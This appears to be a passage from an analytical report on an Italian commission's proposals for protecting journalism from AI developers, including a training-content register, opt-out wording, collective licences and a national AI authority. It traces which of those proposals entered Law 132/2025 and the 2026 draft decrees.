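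An opt-out does little good if the publisher can't tell when a developer ignores it. In a civil case, the publisher has to show that the developer copied its work, but the evidence is on the developer's servers. A chatbot's answer may draw on many articles without repeating any of them, and a sentence it does repeat could have come from another site that quoted the newspaper. If the publisher does prove copying, the developer can still reply that the exception covers it.

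The commission's members recognised that publishers have less money and technical knowledge than developers. They noted that legislatures can help a weaker party by creating presumptions in its favour, reversing the burden of proof, imposing compulsory licences or requiring transparency. Their recommendations relied on transparency, and the stronger measures appeared only in the appendix.

### The register

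The AI Act was nearly final when the members wrote. It would require developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. An explanatory passage in the Act says the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. A developer could, for example, list the main databases it used and describe its other sources in prose.

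The commission wanted Italy to go further and require developers to keep a register of the copyrighted news content they used. Developers would have to update it at manageable intervals to reflect new licences and opt-outs.

Suppose a small newspaper in Calabria publishes an investigation into a hospital contract in March. In April, an AI developer's crawler, a program that collects web pages, copies the article for training. The newspaper adds an opt-out to its site in May.

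Under the AI Act, the publisher would have to consult the developer's public summary. The European Commission's July 2025 template asks large developers to name the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by volume. A small newspaper might well not be listed. If it was, the publisher would learn that the developer had taken something from its site, but not which articles.

A complete register would list the hospital story. The commission did not specify whether entries would have dates. If this one did, the publisher would see that the story was copied a month before its opt-out. It would probably have no claim, because the exception covers accessible articles whose owners have not opted out. If the date were in June instead, the publisher would have some basis for a lawsuit. Neither document would show whether the story had influenced any particular answer.

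The register had serious practical problems. Copyright arises automatically, so it covers nearly every recent news article on the web, and a developer would have to identify and list almost all the journalism in an enormous training set. The members did not specify who could inspect the register or what the penalty for a false entry would be. They provisionally extended the duty to "deployers", the AI Act's term for those who use AI systems professionally. Read literally, this would require a newspaper that used a chatbot to draft headlines to list the contents of a training set it had never seen.

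Most of the leading developers are also outside Italy. The AI Act's copyright duties apply to any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. A stricter Italian rule would have been harder to enforce, and developers could have challenged it as a departure from common European rules.

### Opt-outs, licences and signatures

Italian newspapers often print "riproduzione riservata" ("reproduction reserved") at the end of articles. The commission wanted a similar standard phrase to exclude articles from AI training. This would be simple for publishers, but crawlers would have to recognise the phrase, and it would not cover copies that other websites published without it. It also could not remove an article from a model already trained on it.

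The members hoped that a credible right to opt out would persuade developers to pay publishers, and said they did not want publishers to opt out en masse. To make deals easier, they proposed model contracts and collective licences, which let one organisation license the work of many publishers. Collective licences would help small newspapers that no developer would bother to negotiate with individually. The members did not suggest how publishers should divide the money.

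They also wanted AI systems to identify the sources of their answers. A system that looks up documents before it answers can do this fairly easily, but one that relies only on its training usually can't trace a statement to its source.

To help readers recognise reliable journalism, the commission recommended that journalists digitally sign and time-stamp their work, perhaps using a blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to alter. The news agency ANSA had already tried such a system. The members had their own report time-stamped by a research group at the Politecnico di Milano.

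A signature can show who issued an article and that nobody has changed it since, and a time stamp can help settle which of two versions came first. This would be useful against sites that impersonate newspapers. A signature would not prove that the article was true or that a person wrote it, because a reporter can sign a chatbot's text.

For the 2024 elections, the members asked online platforms to adopt effective policies against manipulated text, audio and video. This was milder than the legal duty to remove false content that Benanti had suggested in January. EU law on digital services discourages member states from adding their own rules for platforms, which may be why the commission made only a request.

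### Fair compensation

Since Italy implemented the 2019 directive, its copyright law has required online platforms to negotiate fair compensation with publishers for using their journalism. If they cannot agree, the communications regulator, AGCOM, can set the amount. Meta challenged AGCOM's criteria in an Italian administrative court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in 2023.

The commission thought the scheme might also apply to AI but recommended only that the government monitor it, which was sensible while the court case was pending. The members also pointed out a technical obstacle: nobody could reliably trace an AI system's output to particular articles automatically and in real time.

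The EU court ruled on 12 May 2026 that fair compensation is compatible with EU law if it is payment for permission to use the publications, according to the press release *Gli Stati membri possono prevedere che gli editori di giornali abbiano diritto* (Corte di giustizia, 2026). Publishers must be free to refuse permission or give it for free, and a platform that does not use their work cannot be made to pay. The court also accepted that Italy may require platforms to hand over the data needed to calculate the payment and forbid them from making articles less visible during negotiations.

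The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Meta v. AGCOM* calls the judgment an important endorsement of the Italian model. That is fair, although the Italian court still has to check that the law meets the conditions.

The case was not about training AI. If the same conditions applied to AI training, a publisher would first have to show that a developer had used its articles, which is the problem the register was meant to solve. But the court accepted the duty to share data because only the platforms know what their use of journalism is worth, and publishers could make the same argument about AI developers.

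### A national authority

The members believed none of their measures would work without a national authority or agency for AI. The AI Act would require each member state to designate authorities to supervise AI systems and to approve the bodies that assess them. The commission urged Italy to act at once, as Spain had.

The commission wanted the new body to have strong scientific expertise and to coordinate other regulators. For journalism, the body would encourage partnerships between publishers, technology companies and universities, fund trials of new tools, and promote training and voluntary codes of conduct. But the evidence the commission's members cited gave little reason to rely on codes. A 2023 study of AI policies at 52 news organisations found that only 8% set out how to hold people accountable.

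### Did the report go into the AI bill?

In October 2024 Barachini said the commission's report had been incorporated into the AI bill then before the Senate. He was speaking at the launch of Digitalmeet, a digital literacy festival, and the Italian news agency Adnkronos reported his remarks. He called the report very substantial and mentioned protecting copyright, making AI-generated content transparent and creating a deepfake offence.

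The timing fits his claim, as the cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024, four weeks after Benanti signed the report. The Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) lists Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, as the bill's formal sponsors. The Senate passed it in March 2025, the lower house amended it in June, and it became Law 132/2025 in September. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025) dates the law's entry into force to 10 October and describes Italy as the first EU country with a comprehensive AI law of its own.

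The government then prepared decrees to fill in the details. The main draft is the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), which reached parliament on 3 July 2026.

| Commission's proposal | Law 132/2025 | July 2026 draft decree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of news content used in training | None | No chapter on copyright | Dropped |
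| Standard opt-out wording | Keeps the existing opt-out but sets no wording | No chapter on copyright | Dropped |
| Model contracts and collective licences | None | No chapter on copyright | Dropped |
| Sources named in AI answers | None | No chapter on the press | Dropped |
| Signed and time-stamped journalism | None | No chapter on the press | Dropped |
| Monitoring of fair compensation | None; the scheme continues under copyright law | No chapter on copyright | Dropped |
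| National AI authority | Two existing agencies | Sets out their powers and those of other regulators | Changed |
| Human-centred approach | A general principle | Repeats the principle | Adopted |

Article 25 of the law confirms that Italy's existing copyright exception for text and data mining, with its opt-out, applies to AI systems. It also specifies that copyright protects works of the human intellect, including those made with AI's help if they result from the author's own intellectual work. The commission had left AI-generated works for separate study, noting that existing law already required a predominant human contribution. Article 26 makes it an offence to mine works in breach of the rules, which gives publishers a new deterrent, though they still have to discover the breach.

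The law also makes it harder to introduce the register later. Article 16 gave the government twelve months to write rules on the data used to train AI, including remedies and penalties. But in areas covered by the AI Act, those rules cannot add to the Act's obligations. A register for general-purpose models would add one, so it would need a separate law.

Transparency initially had better prospects. In October 2024, Bartoli told the lower house that the AI Act and the government's bill would both require transparency about journalism produced with AI (*Audizione Commissione Cultura Camera*). But the final Italian law has no general duty to label such journalism. The AI Act does require labels on AI-produced text that informs the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most newspapers could use that exception.

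The deepfake offence did become law. Article 26 sets a prison term of one to five years for anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by spreading, without their consent, images, videos or voices that have been falsified with AI and could pass as genuine. The commission had described deepfakes as a tool for fraud, blackmail and defamation, but had not recommended a new crime. Barachini may have been listing the bill's contents rather than the commission's contributions to it.

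His statement is still direct evidence that the government used the report, though he had an interest in making his commission look influential. It cannot mean that the government adopted the whole report. The resemblances prove little by themselves. The *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the text of the law, promotes a human-centred use of AI in its first article, but this language was common in European AI policy well before the commission met.

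The choice of authorities is also weak evidence of influence, because the AI Act required Italy to designate some. The commission had left open whether Italy should have an authority, which is usually independent of the government, or an agency, which usually is not. The government chose two agencies: AgID, its digital agency, to promote AI and oversee the bodies that assess it, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) to carry out inspections and impose penalties. It acted later than the commission had wanted and missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025.

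### The decrees and the commission's later fate

The main draft decree has 51 articles. It would give AgID and ACN their detailed powers and confirm a role for the financial regulators and, for certain high-risk systems, the privacy authority. It also covers AI in schools, the professions, work, health care and public administration. A companion draft in the Senato della Repubblica's series *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) was sent to parliament on 24 June. It deals with police use of AI and with criminal and civil liability.

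In the main draft, the chapter closest to the commission's concerns is about data, algorithms and mathematical methods. Its heading also refers to business information and technical and industrial experience, the terms Italy's industrial property code uses to define trade secrets. This suggests the chapter is more about protecting developers' information than disclosing it to publishers.

The government sent the main draft to the Senate before receiving the opinions of the privacy authority and the two AI agencies, saying it was urgent. The privacy authority gave its opinion on 14 July (Garante Privacy, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna*, 2026). It is unclear whether the government has since adopted the decree.

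There is little record of the commission after its report. In a talk later in 2024, Benanti still spoke as its chair. The members had identified topics for further study, such as how to decide whether a text counts as AI-generated, but there is no known second report. There is also no known announcement that the department dissolved the commission, so it may simply have stopped meeting.
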